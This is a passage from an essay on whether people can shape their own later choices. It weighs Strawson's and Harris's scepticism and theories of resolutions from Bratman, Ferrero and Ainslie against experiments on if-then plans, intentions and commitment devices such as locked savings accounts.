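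Strawson's argument threatens the idea that people deserve praise and blame. If he is right, nobody deserves to suffer merely for having done wrong, and he says that punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour. This follows from his argument as a claim about ultimate desert, but it would be a bad guide to almost anything else. Thinking doesn't change anyone's natural hair colour, whereas a person who expects a fine, or who feels ashamed of what they did last month, may behave differently next month. Someone who gives up on desert therefore still has reason to distinguish what people can change by thinking from what they can't.

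Strawson takes a good deal of self-influence for granted in the Basic Argument. In the most favourable case he can imagine, L guides the choice of M, and M guides the choice of N, so at each stage an earlier state of the person successfully shapes a later one. He objects that the series has no first member for which the person could be responsible, not that any stage fails to work. Psychologists can investigate whether the stages work in real people.

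## How earlier thoughts and plans guide later ones

Suppose on Thursday Mara tries to think of an excuse to give Dev, who runs the card game. She puts her phone away, asks herself what he would believe, and waits. A few seconds later she thinks, "My sister is coming to supper." Mara decided to look for an excuse, but she did not decide to think of that one, because she would already have had to be thinking of it to choose it.

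If even an excuse comes to her like this, we can reasonably ask how much control she has when she makes a resolution on Sunday and acts on it five days later.

### Thoughts that arrive on their own

In *Mental ballistics* (2003), Galen Strawson argues that nearly all thinking happens to people and is not something they do. People can set their minds at a problem, clear their heads, and keep their attention on a topic. He calls this activity catalytic because it prepares the way for a thought without supplying its content. After that, people can only wait to see what comes. Strawson compares the arrival of a thought to the fall after someone jumps off a wall, where the jump is an action but the fall is not a further one. He extends this view to decisions, and in a passage that the philosopher Wayne Wu quotes, he describes the step from reasoning to choice as "really just reflex; distinctively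 rational reflex".

Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, collects some of Strawson's other comparisons, including a dart entering the board after the throw, a tree growing after somebody planted it, and a body getting fitter through exercise. In each case, a person influences what happens later. The gardener does not perform the tree's growth, but the tree would not be there without the planting. Strawson allows that mental preparation can partly cause the thoughts and choices that follow. So he accepts the causal claim but denies that having the thought is something Mara does.

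Seli thinks Strawson asks too much of an action. If somebody wants to know what 1216 divided by 8 is, works it out, and thinks "152", Strawson says that she lacks intentional control over that thought. Seli argues that if such control required her to know beforehand that she would think "152", she would not have needed to do the calculation. She also relied on mental processes that she doesn't supervise, but so do people who raise an arm, since nerves and muscles carry out most of the movement once it starts. If relying on such processes ruled out control, hardly anything would count as an action. Seli prefers to say that people do some things directly and others by setting a process going.

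Strawson remarks that much bodily movement is also ballistic, so he might accept the comparison with the arm. In that case, thinking is about as passive as waving, which is a much less alarming conclusion. He also appeals to his own experience of thinking, which feels mostly like waiting. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about agency may have influenced that experience, in which case it is not additional evidence for those beliefs.

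According to Seli, Alfred Mele, who devised the zygote argument, distinguishes trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. When Mele wants to remember what he had for dinner on a certain day, he asks himself what else he did that day. He can't choose to have the memory, but he can make it more likely to come back by asking the question. Mara did the same when she asked herself what Dev would believe.

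People can also correct a train of thought while it is under way, unlike the path of a thrown dart. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses ballistic flight and remote control to illustrate the difference between causing something and controlling it. Mara remembers that Dev knows her sister is abroad, so she drops the excuse and tries again. The memory came to her unbidden too, as Strawson would point out, but it came because she was looking for something Dev would believe. Over a minute of thinking, her aim affects which thoughts occur to her and which she keeps, even though she selected none of them in advance.

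### Deciding what to decide

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris makes a similar point about decisions in his book *Free Will*, where he writes that "you cannot decide what you will decide to do" (quoted in Goodreads' *Free Will Quotes*). On one reading this is hard to dispute. If Mara decides on Thursday that on Friday she will decide to stay at home, she has simply decided to stay at home. Leibniz accepted this when he said that we do not will to will.

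On Harris's view, what Mara does beforehand can affect what she will decide. In *The Marionette's Lament* (2014), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he says he and Dennett agree that present thoughts and actions influence later ones. His example in *Free Will and "Free Will"* (2012) is learning Mandarin. If he goes to classes, hires a tutor and takes a holiday in China, those efforts will one day cause him to speak Mandarin, probably badly. Whether he learns the language depends on what he does. Derk Pereboom similarly grants in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017) that people whose actions are causally determined could still shape and control them in robust ways.

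In an extract that The Marginalian (2016) reprints, Harris traces each new choice to "a wilderness of prior causes" that you can't see and didn't create. This is true of many, perhaps most, of the causes of Friday's decision, but not of Sunday's resolution, which Mara made and can remember making. If Harris replies that the resolution has unseen causes of its own, he is repeating Strawson's regress, which concerns the source claim.

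Harris has a separate argument about the sense of self-direction. He compares it to the impression that we see everything in front of us sharply and all at once. In fact only the centre of the visual field is sharp, the eyes keep jumping about, and people can notice some of this if they pay attention. He thinks that close attention to one's own mind likewise dispels the feeling of being the conscious source of one's thoughts. Perhaps it does. But someone who watches a thought appear is observing a single moment, and Mara's influence on Friday's decision is a connection between moments five days apart. She could no more find it by watching her mind on Friday than a gardener could find the planting by staring at the tree. (Unconscious brain activity before a choice raises a different worry, that conscious thought comes too late to matter.)

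Mara refuses the game because she decided to, but she didn't decide to decide, so it is unclear in what sense deciding is something she does. Philosophers usually look for the answer in what caused the decision, but in *Determining the Future*, Soteriou looks at what happens after it.

Once Mara has decided to refuse, she plans on the assumption that she will. She can drop this assumption simply by changing her mind, whereas she would need new evidence to drop an equally firm assumption that the tide will be in at six on Friday. She also knows that she will refuse only if she does something, so she can't just wait for it to happen. When she keeps Friday free for supper, or says no to Dev, Soteriou describes her as remembering *to do* what she committed herself to. This is different from remembering *that* she decided it, which she could do long after giving up the plan. By acting on the commitment,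 she grants Sunday's decision its authority and so makes it true that on Sunday she succeeded in determining what she would do.

What Mara does on Friday can give Sunday's resolution a new status without changing the past, just as a goal scored in the tenth minute becomes the winning goal only at the final whistle. A harder case for Soteriou is one in which Mara bangs her head straight after making the resolution and forgets it. It seems that she still decided, and that deciding was still something she did, although she did nothing afterwards to give the decision any authority. His account explains how a past decision keeps its authority over someone better than it explains what made the decision hers to begin with.

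### What a plan contributes

Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. When he next gets the chance, he finds that the resolution is now only the memory of an idea, and that "nothing prevents me from gambling". Ferrero (2006) quotes the passage in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* and says that the gambler isn't weak-willed. His problem affects every resolution, because anyone who can make a decision can also cancel it.

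The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people have limited time to think and a lot to coordinate, so they settle some questions early and plan around the answers. Once Mara has decided against Friday's game, she can invite a friend to supper and stop considering anything that would clash with it. Deciding early is useful only if the question mostly stays settled. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman attributes this stability to habits and dispositions. By default, people don't reconsider what they intend, though they can, and sometimes they should. If Mara learned that the game was a farewell for a dying friend and that nobody was playing for money, it would be silly to stick to her plan.

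Bratman can reply that Sartre's gambler doesn't need anything to prevent him from gambling, as long as he doesn't reopen the question of whether to gamble. But this reply is little help to a gambler who has already reopened it.

Ferrero worries instead that if Mara's disposition not to reconsider is enough to lead her to refuse, keeping a resolution would be rather like yawning, which happens by itself unless you stifle it. He doesn't attribute this view to Bratman, who denies that following through with a plan is like following through with a tennis swing. But Ferrero thinks we still need to know what the earlier decision contributes if the person is to remain fully active when the time comes.

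He imagines a philosopher who decides today to spill some ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate her point about intentional action. She could take a pill that will give her convulsions at the right moment, but that would take away her control. She could precommit in an extreme way, by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink. She would then stay in control, but she would have a reason that has nothing to do with why spilling the ink was a good idea. Or she could simply decide, and tomorrow spill the ink because she decided to. An ordinary decision like this leaves her in control without adding an unrelated reason.

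Ferrero proposes that an ordinary decision needn't have any effect. Suppose the whole case for refusing were obvious to Mara whenever she thought about it. She would reach the same answer from scratch on Sunday, Wednesday and Friday, and she could count on herself to refuse. In a causal graph, this is a fork in which last month's loss leads to the resolution and, separately, to the refusal. Mara fully controls what she does on Friday, but Sunday's resolution makes no difference to it.

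Real people can't go through all their reasoning every time, so they rely on memory. Ferrero thinks memory mainly preserves the conclusion, "don't play on Friday", as something Mara has already found to be correct. Whether she can recall reaching it matters much less. When she remembers the conclusion on Friday, she accepts it unless something makes her question it. Ferrero counts this acceptance as something she does, even though it takes hardly any effort. That is his answer to the gambler, who treats his own resolution as a mere past event. It also restores the arrow from resolution to refusal in the graph. Without Sunday's thinking, Mara would have to work out what to do with Dev on the phone, and she might get it wrong.

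Ferrero's account works best for people whose reasons still look good to them when the time comes to act. He accepts this, saying that genuine decisions presuppose such stability and that people who expect to waver need other tools, such as precommitments. But someone who resolves to give up gambling usually expects to waver, so Ferrero has least to say about the resolutions that people find hardest to keep.

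### Is Mara obeying orders?

Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, describe a dilemma that several philosophers have found in cases like this. If Mara refuses on Friday simply because she decided to on Sunday, she seems to be obeying an earlier self. If she judges for herself on Friday, Sunday's decision seems to have settled nothing.

If she thinks again, Sunday's decision may still affect what she concludes, because it may have left her with better arguments, a clearer memory of what the last game cost, and a supper guest. But if she always thought again, she could never settle a question, and making up her mind early would lose much of its point.

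David Velleman's solution is that a decision must give the later self a reason to carry it out. Mara then refuses of her own accord on Friday, because she sees a reason to. Sarah Paul suggests that this reason might come from the effect of breaking the resolution, which would give Mara evidence that her decisions don't determine what she does and so make them harder to rely on. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that Mara would then be acting for the wrong reason. She resolved to refuse because gambling was costing her money, but on this view she refuses at least partly to protect her autonomy or her trust in her own decisions. They add that giving people a new reason can be a way of coercing them, as when a robber says "your money or your life" and gives his victim an excellent reason to hand over the money.

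The comparison with the robber seems unfair to Paul, since Mara has her own interest in being able to rely on herself. But the point about motives is good, because people who keep to an ordinary plan are rarely thinking about their record of keeping plans.

Bratman proposes a principle that doesn't treat an intention as an extra reason to act. If Mara intends to refuse and remains confident all week that her grounds are good enough, the principle requires her either to refuse or to change her mind about the grounds. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that people can also use the demands of consistency to coerce each other. For example, if you plan to clean your whole house, and a neighbour scatters dirty laundry on your floor and blocks the doors, you must either wash the laundry or abandon the plan.

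Bratman, who didn't devise the principle to solve this dilemma, defends it by saying that someone who switches between equally good options for no reason lacks a unified point of view over time. Nefsky and Tenenbaum also disagree with this defense. They imagine a shopper who asks for the red shirt, then the blue, then the red again, and finally the blue. The shopper is indecisive but thinks all along that the two shirts are equally good.

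In a 2010 paper, Ferrero treated advance decisions as a way of dividing up the work of deliberation. If Mara can think at least as well on Sunday as on Friday, and can expect that she would reach the same answer again, she has a reason on Friday not to deliberate again. This fits her case, because few people reason at their best just before a card game. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that it doesn't fit ordinary plans. You may decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch, although at noon you will know better what you feel like eating. You still act autonomously if you just get the burrito, and it would also be fine to reconsider on the way. They also object that the proposal turns your earlier self into something like an expert adviser.

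Their own view is that there was never a problem. Mara decided on Sunday and Mara refuses on Friday, so nobody is giving her orders. To state the dilemma, you have to treat her as one person who can decide now and act later. To find it troubling, you have to treat Sunday's Mara as somebody else. They point out that every action takes time. Someone walking to the library keeps acting on the intention she set out with, and she isn't obeying anyone when she crosses the second street. An intention can last for five days in the same way and then move her to act. (An implementation intention, such as "if Dev rings, I will say no", is an attempt to make this more reliable.)

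Temptation is a harder case, because Mara may keep to her plan on Friday by refusing to consult her present judgment. Nefsky and Tenenbaum imagine someone who has promised her aunt a quilt and chants "quilt for auntie!" to avoid thinking about an invitation to a karaoke bar. They argue that people also do this without any earlier plan. Someone diving into a freezing pool to retrieve a wedding ring may chant "must get the ring" to avoid thinking about whether it is worth the cold. So the time between decision and action doesn't create the difficulty. That seems right, but both cases are still puzzling.

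Nefsky and Tenenbaum are convincing about agency. If Mara's own intention moved her to refuse, then she refused, even though the intention was five days old. But they say less about what makes an intention last. In one of their examples, someone decides to take up Tai Chi and is immediately hit on the head by a stray baseball, which makes her forget the decision. If she later remembers only that she made it, she can treat it as advice, but it no longer moves her directly. Most resolutions fail instead because, when the time comes, people would rather do something else.

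### How a forecast about yourself can come true

The psychiatrist George Ainslie tried to explain both why this happens and how people sometimes prevent it. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he starts from the way people and other animals discount rewards that they have to wait for. If A is the size of a reward, D is the delay, and k measures impatience, the reward's present value is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

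This curve is a hyperbola, steep when the reward is close and nearly flat when it is far away. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 1 per day. Mara would get 50 units of enjoyment from playing on Friday evening. If she stays at home, she gets 100 units a day and a half later, when she wakes up on Sunday with her rent money intact.

When she makes her resolution, the game is five days away. Playing is worth 50/6, or 8.3, and staying at home is worth 100/7.5, or 13.3, so she resolves to stay at home. By Friday morning, half a day before the game, each is worth 33.3. On Friday evening playing is worth 50 and staying at home is worth 40, so she plays, although she has learned nothing new since her resolution. If she had discounted rewards by the same fraction for every day of delay, both values would have grown at the same rate and she would never have switched.

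Now suppose Mara thinks tonight's choice settles what she will do on a series of Fridays. She adds up the present value of every game, and of every morning after staying at home.

| Fridays in the series | Always playing | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 61.9 | 60.8 |
| 5 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

With five Fridays at stake, refusing looks slightly better. The later Fridays are all far enough away for the larger reward to look larger, and together they outweigh the appeal of tonight's game. Considering the Fridays together wouldn't help someone who discounted rewards by a constant fraction for each week of delay, because each extra week would favour whichever option she already preferred tonight.

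Ainslie uses recursive self-prediction to explain why tonight's choice should affect the others. Mara doesn't know what she will do on later Fridays, and some of her best evidence is what she has done so far. If she refuses tonight, she has more reason to expect that she will refuse next week. That expectation gives her more to lose by playing next week, so she becomes more likely to refuse. If she plays tonight, the same process makes her more likely to play next week.

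She refuses tonight only if she thinks doing so will make her much more likely to refuse on later Fridays. Suppose she is sure that she will play on the other four Fridays whatever she does tonight. Refusing tonight is then worth 53.6 in total and playing is worth 63.6, so she gives up and plays. If she is instead sure that she will refuse on the other four whatever she does tonight, refusing is worth 64.1 and playing is worth 74.1, so she still plays, telling herself that one game won't hurt. For her to refuse in a five-week series, she must think that refusing tonight raises her chance of refusing on each later Friday by about 95 percentage points. If she looks ten weeks ahead, about 65 points is enough.

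In this model, what Mara expects herself to do is one of the causes of what she does. If a friend convinced her on Friday afternoon that she would always go back to the table, and changed nothing else, she would play. Her expectation has causes too, including what she did on earlier Fridays, so by refusing once she can influence what she does later. Mill thought believing change is impossible discourages people who already wish to change. Ainslie's model gives one possible explanation. If Mara is sure she will always go back, refusing tonight gains her nothing on later Fridays, so she loses her main reason to resist.

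Bratman objected that this sort of reasoning confuses evidence with effects. If tonight's refusal is only evidence that Mara is the kind of person who refuses, then refusing in order to get that evidence won't make later Fridays go any better. This objection would be strong if Mara never considered the evidence again. But next Friday she will remember tonight's refusal and act partly on what she infers from it, so the refusal does have an effect. The effect lasts only as long as she treats the refusal as a precedent, which she could stop doing.

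The method also fails if there are exactly five Fridays. After one week only four are left, which is not enough, so Mara would refuse once and then go back to playing. If she foresaw this, she would have no reason to refuse even once. The method works only if she doesn't know which Friday will be the last.

She also has some choice about what belongs in the series, so she can tell herself that tonight is Dev's birthday and doesn't count. Ainslie thinks this problem explains why many drinkers find it easier to give up altogether than to drink moderately, since "never" leaves much less to argue about than "not too much". But the clear rule has drawbacks too. People who treat every choice as a test of character can become rigid, and a single lapse can do far more damage than one drink or card game otherwise would.

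Ferrero wouldn't regard this as simply keeping a decision. He lists Ainslie among the writers who treat decisions as precommitments, because the threat to Mara's good record gives her an incentive that wasn't among her original reasons for stopping. Nefsky and Tenenbaum could say of Ainslie what they said of Paul, whose "indirect cost" of breaking a decision is very close to Ainslie's damaged expectation. These are good reasons not to explain every ordinary plan, such as one for lunch, in Ainslie's way. But they matter less in Mara's case, because by Friday evening her original reasons are worth only 40 to her and she needs something to make up the difference.

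The exact numbers are not very reliable. If k is 1 per day, £100 in a week would be worth £12.50 now, and few people are that impatient about money. People also don't add up fractions before a card game. Ainslie needs only the rougher claim that people resist temptation better when they see one choice as a precedent for many. To test that claim, a researcher would have to change how people see the choice and then observe what they do.

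## Experiments that change a plan and measure the later act

In *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (1997), the psychologists Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked university students to name a difficult project and an easy one that they meant to finish over the Christmas holidays. They also asked whether the students had decided when and where to start. Students with such a plan completed 62% of the difficult projects, compared with 22% for those without one. For easy projects the difference was small (84% with a plan, 78% without).

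These students chose whether to plan, so the figures don't show that planning helped. Conscientious students may plan more and also finish more, even if their plans have no effect. Mara's bad loss raised the same problem.

Gollwitzer and Brandstätter therefore also ran an experiment. They gave every student the same difficult goal, to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve and send it in within two days. They asked a randomly chosen half of the students to decide when and where they would write it. Roughly three quarters of these students sent the report on time, compared with about a third of the others.

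Random assignment breaks the link between a plan and the planner's history, including causes nobody thought to measure. If the two groups then behave differently by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from what the experimenters did.

Researchers in these experiments asked people to plan, and the request itself may have effects. It could remind people of the goal or make them feel that somebody is checking on them. A good experiment therefore gives the comparison group everything except the plan. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) describes an experiment by Epton and Armitage, who gave 133 British office workers a sheet listing obstacles to exercise and ways of dealing with them. Some workers only ticked the items that applied to them, while others drew lines joining each obstacle to a response. Two months later, the workers who had drawn lines reported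 exercising more than before, and those who had ticked items reported exercising less, though nobody checked these reports. Both groups had read about ways to deal with the obstacles.

### If-then plans outside the laboratory

The office workers formed implementation intentions when they joined an obstacle to a response. These are plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". Gollwitzer introduced the idea in 1993 to settle an old dispute in German psychology. Narziss Ach thought an intention was only an association between a situation and a response. Kurt Lewin thought it was more like a need, which drives a person to satisfy it. Gollwitzer proposed that people have both kinds of intention. "I want to stop gambling" sets a goal, and "if Dev rings, I will say no" ties a response to a cue.

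According to Bieleke and colleagues, an if-then plan makes people notice the cue more readily, even when noticing it interferes with what they are doing, and then give the planned response with little further thought. The researchers call this strategic automaticity because people deliberately set up a response that later runs more or less by itself.

The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* summarises a trial by Sheeran and Orbell in which 114 women at a rural English medical practice filled in questionnaires about cervical screening. Some also wrote down when, where and how they would book their appointment. According to their medical records, 92% of the planners went for screening within three months of being invited, compared with 69% of the others. However, nearly all of these women already wanted to go, and only half of those who received a questionnaire returned it.

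Nickerson and Rogers tested plans on a much larger scale, among 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers phoned some of them to ask whether they intended to vote, then what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% in this group and 42.9% among people who got no call. Most of the people called didn't answer. If the calls affected only those who did, they raised turnout among them by about 4.1 percentage points. The estimate was 9.1 points in households with one eligible voter, and there was no detectable effect in households with several, perhaps because people who live with other voters already make arrangements. Because the comparison group got no call, these results don't separate the effect of making a plan from the effect of being reminded to vote.

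In a 2011 study, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested whether prompting employees of a large company to plan a flu shot made them more likely to get one. Every employee received a mailing with the times of the workplace clinics. Some mailings also had a space to write down a date and time, and others had a space for the date only. The vaccination rate was 33.1% among employees whose mailing had no space. It was 4.2 percentage points higher with the space for a date and time, and 1.5 points higher with the space for a date only, though the smaller difference could have been due to chance.

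A vaccination takes one visit, but exercise has to be kept up. In 2018 Mariana Carrera and colleagues tested whether planning helps people do that. They asked some of 877 gym members to choose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and asked the rest to record when they had exercised over the previous two. Planning had no effect on attendance, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a small benefit. This is discouraging for Mara if she wants to give up gambling altogether, since she would have to refuse every week. It is less relevant if she wants to refuse once, on a known evening, because that is more like getting a flu jab.

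### How large the effect is

Researchers combine experiments like these by converting each result to a common scale. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an effect of 0.65, the result that made such plans famous. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The effect on behaviour was at the bottom of that range, well below the 2006 figure. The table also converts each figure into the chance that a randomly picked planner did better than a randomly picked non-planner, which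 would be 50% if planning had no effect. The conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Estimate | *d* | Chance that the planner did better |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, 94 tests | 0.65 | 68% |
| 2025, all 642 tests | 0.36 | 60% |
| 2025, behaviour only | 0.27 | 58% |
| 2025, all tests, corrected by trim-and-fill | 0.35 | 60% |
| 2025, all tests, corrected by robust Bayesian method | 0.15 | 54% |

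The corrections are for publication bias, which arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In 2006 this did not look like a problem, since the published and unpublished studies gave almost the same average, but the later analysis found strong signs of it. Trim-and-fill, which estimates the missing results from how lopsided the published ones are, barely changed the average. The robust Bayesian method, which averages over many models of publication bias, more than halved it. Both corrected averages cover outcomes of every kind, including thoughts and feelings, so the corrected effect on behaviour could be lower still.

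Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the harsher correction, the robust Bayesian method, can pull real effects towards zero in two ways. By default it assumes that small effects are likelier than large ones, and it gives a 50% prior probability to an average effect of exactly zero. This is a fair warning about small or ambiguous sets of studies, but it seems less serious for if-then plans, because the same analysis found overwhelming evidence that the average effect is not zero. The models with no effect therefore get almost no weight in the final average, and with hundreds of tests the starting assumption about size shouldn't matter much either. The correction still depends on guesses about which studies are missing, and those guesses can't be checked against studies nobody has seen.

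So 0.65 is almost certainly too high. The true average effect on behaviour is probably small, though small effects on voting or vaccination can matter a good deal when it takes only a letter to produce them.

The size of the effect also varied with the kind of plan. Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers, reports from the 2025 analysis that plans in a true if-then form had an effect of 0.43, against 0.29 for other formats. Rehearsed plans had an effect of 0.45, against 0.33 for the rest. These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so something other than format or rehearsal might explain the differences. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a review of 42 studies of children whose average age was about ten, found a small-to-medium effect, which suggests that the method doesn't require adult self-control.

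The effect of planning also depended on motivation. *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) reports an experiment in which some participants formed if-then plans and others didn't. The researchers also measured how strongly each participant held the goal, and the plans helped those who held it strongly. If Mara doesn't much care about giving up cards, rehearsing a line to say to Dev probably won't help her.

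### Plans that people can still drop

Strategic automaticity raises a worry about agency, because if Mara says "no" automatically the moment Dev rings, her refusal on Friday begins to resemble Ferrero's yawn.

Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments that Legrand and colleagues ran with a total of 240 students. The students had to pick a matching card on a screen as quickly as possible. One matching card always appeared before the others, so picking it was the quickest choice, but it came with an unpleasant consequence. Some students had only the goal of being quick, while others had an if-then plan to press the key as soon as they saw a match.

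When the consequence was pressing the space bar repeatedly, students with only the goal picked the early card less and less, going from 73% of the time in the first quarter of the experiment to 63% in the last. Students with the plan kept picking it (74%, then 77%). When the consequence was losing money, both groups picked it less and less. Students with the plan went from 72% to 31%, a steeper fall than in the other group.

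The plan therefore made people persist through a nuisance but not through a real loss. This roughly fits Bratman's view that an intention should resist reconsideration without ruling it out. If Mara has planned to say no and Dev tells her that it is a farewell for a dying friend, nothing in these results suggests that she would refuse automatically. But card-matching is very different from gambling, and nobody in the experiment was fighting a habit.

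### How much of a changed intention reaches behaviour

Mara's resolution on Sunday may be just an intention to refuse, without any if-then plan. People often fail to do what they intend, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. For example, only about half of those who intend to exercise do so.

Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined reviews covering 465 studies and found a correlation of 0.42 between what people intended and what they later did (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Much of this may come from people intending to keep doing what they already do. In the studies that accounted for what people were already doing, the correlation fell to 0.22.

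To find out whether intentions change behaviour, researchers have to change the intentions. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment, such as a persuasive message, had strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. They looked at what the participants did afterwards. Conner and Norman report the results of this review and of two later ones of the same kind. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) covered only exercise, and McDermott and colleagues (2016) covered exercise and healthy eating.

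| Review | Experiments | Effect on intention (*d*) | Effect on behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In every review, the change in people's behaviour was between a third and two thirds as large as the change in their intentions. The changed intentions may not account for all of the change in behaviour, because the treatments may also have affected behaviour in other ways. For example, a frightening film about lung disease might strengthen a smoker's intention to quit and also make cigarettes taste worse.

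Webb and Sheeran found evidence of such routes. They also examined 15 experiments that had not changed intentions significantly (*d* = 0.07), and behaviour in these still changed by 0.20. The 47 successful experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more than these did and behaviour by 0.16 more, which is a little over a quarter as much. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that the simple division overstates the effect of intentions.

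Intentions seem to cause some of the change in behaviour. Among the experiments Webb and Sheeran reviewed, those that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. Statistical tests suggested that the change in intention accounted for part, but not all, of the treatments' effect on behaviour. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for if-then plans, because researchers can ask someone to make a plan but can't directly give anyone a stronger intention. Whatever they use to strengthen it may also affect behaviour in other ways.

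The gap between intention and behaviour exists partly because intentions can fade before the time to act. Conner and Norman cite a study by Conner and Godin in which stable intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 and unstable ones at 0.27. Jekauc and colleagues (2025) recommend help that adapts to a person's situation and motivation from moment to moment, since a single measurement of intention can miss how it changes.

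Intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived areas, possibly because the same goal takes more time, money or effort there. Two people could resolve equally firmly to eat better and get different results because only one lives near a decent shop. Strawson would count this as another kind of luck, which affects how much people can influence their own behaviour as well as whether they deserve credit for it.

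### Deadlines, locked accounts and forfeits

People who know that their intentions fade can turn to precommitment. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch studied it in 2002 with professionals who had to write three papers for a course at MIT. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, participants set their own binding deadlines and lost 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. They had no obvious reason to choose a deadline before the last day of the course, since they could always hand a paper in early. Most still chose earlier deadlines, deliberately exposing themselves to penalties.

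The class with evenly spaced deadlines got grades about three points higher. But each arrangement was given to a whole class, so the classes might have differed in other ways. Ariely and Wertenbroch also randomly assigned 60 people to different deadlines for proofreading three texts over three weeks. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own deadlines found fewer, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest. It seems people know they will procrastinate and can do something about it, but they don't do enough.

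Even this modest benefit may not be general. In a later field experiment, Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman let students set their own deadlines. Many students wanted them, but the deadlines did not make them more likely to finish their tasks.

In a 2006 study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a stricter arrangement in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a bank and offered 710 of them, picked at random, a savings account locked until a date or an amount that the client chose. Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that got the offer than in the control group. The offer group includes everyone who turned the account down, so the difference doesn't simply reflect the thriftiness of those who accepted. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about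 the future were more likely than other women to open an account. We would expect this from Ainslie's curves if the women had some idea of their own impatience.

Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran a similar experiment with Filipino smokers in 2010. Smokers could put money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. A surprise test at a year also showed an effect. If the offer affected only the people who signed, it must have raised their chance of passing at six months by about 27 percentage points.

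Low take-up is a recurring problem. In a trial published in 2015, Scott Halpern and colleagues offered American smokers either a reward for quitting or a scheme that required them to deposit $150 of their own money. Ninety per cent accepted the reward scheme and about 14% accepted the deposit, so more people quit in the reward groups overall (15.7% against 10.2% at six months). But the researchers estimated that, among people who would accept either scheme, the quit rate was 13 percentage points higher with the deposit.

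People can also make commitments that backfire. In another trial in the Philippines, published in 2020, Anett John let savers choose their own penalty for missing instalments. The offer raised savings on average, but 55% of the people who signed up defaulted and had to pay the penalty they had chosen, so their earlier decision affected them mostly by costing them money.

Some of these arrangements influence what an agent later decides, while others influence only what happens. Suppose that on Sunday Mara gives a friend £50, which the friend keeps if Mara plays on Friday. Mara still has to decide on Friday, but the £50 gives her a reason not to play. If she instead leaves all her money with her sister, Dev won't let her play. She might still decide on Friday to play, and then discover that she can't.

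The smoking contract resembles the £50, because smokers could light up whenever they liked. The locked account is only partly like the money left with the sister. The lock took away the decision to withdraw, but clients were still free not to deposit. Those who built up their savings therefore made a series of later decisions to deposit, perhaps because they knew they couldn't spend the money next week. In the account, only those deposits are evidence about later decisions. Both kinds of arrangement show that people can act on a forecast of their own weakness, and which one Mara uses makes no difference to her bank balance.

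### Whose plan was it?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the participants weren't influencing themselves. The experimenter picked who would plan, or offered the account, and so caused whatever followed.

The experimenter did cause the later act, but through the participants' plans. The experimenter plays the same role as the coin in Mara's causal graph, which determined who made a resolution but didn't change the resolution's own effect. If plans had no effect, asking people to make them would have none either, apart from side effects such as reminding them. The experimenter's success is therefore evidence that plans work.

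A more reasonable doubt is whether plans made on request work like the plans people make unprompted. A participant may carry out a plan to please the researcher, and Mara has no researcher to please. *Weakness of the will* (2014) reports that if-then plans seem to help equally whether people chose the goal themselves or adopted one from an experimenter. People may not need to word the plan themselves either. Chou cites a trial by Armitage in which ready-made and self-written plans both reduced drinking, with no significant difference between them. But how well the plans work depends on how much people want the goal, so participants contribute something to the result that the experimenter didn't supply.

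The comparison groups create an error in the opposite direction. People in them can still make their own plans, and some surely do. An experiment therefore compares a group in which nearly everyone plans with one in which some people plan, which makes planning look less useful than it is.

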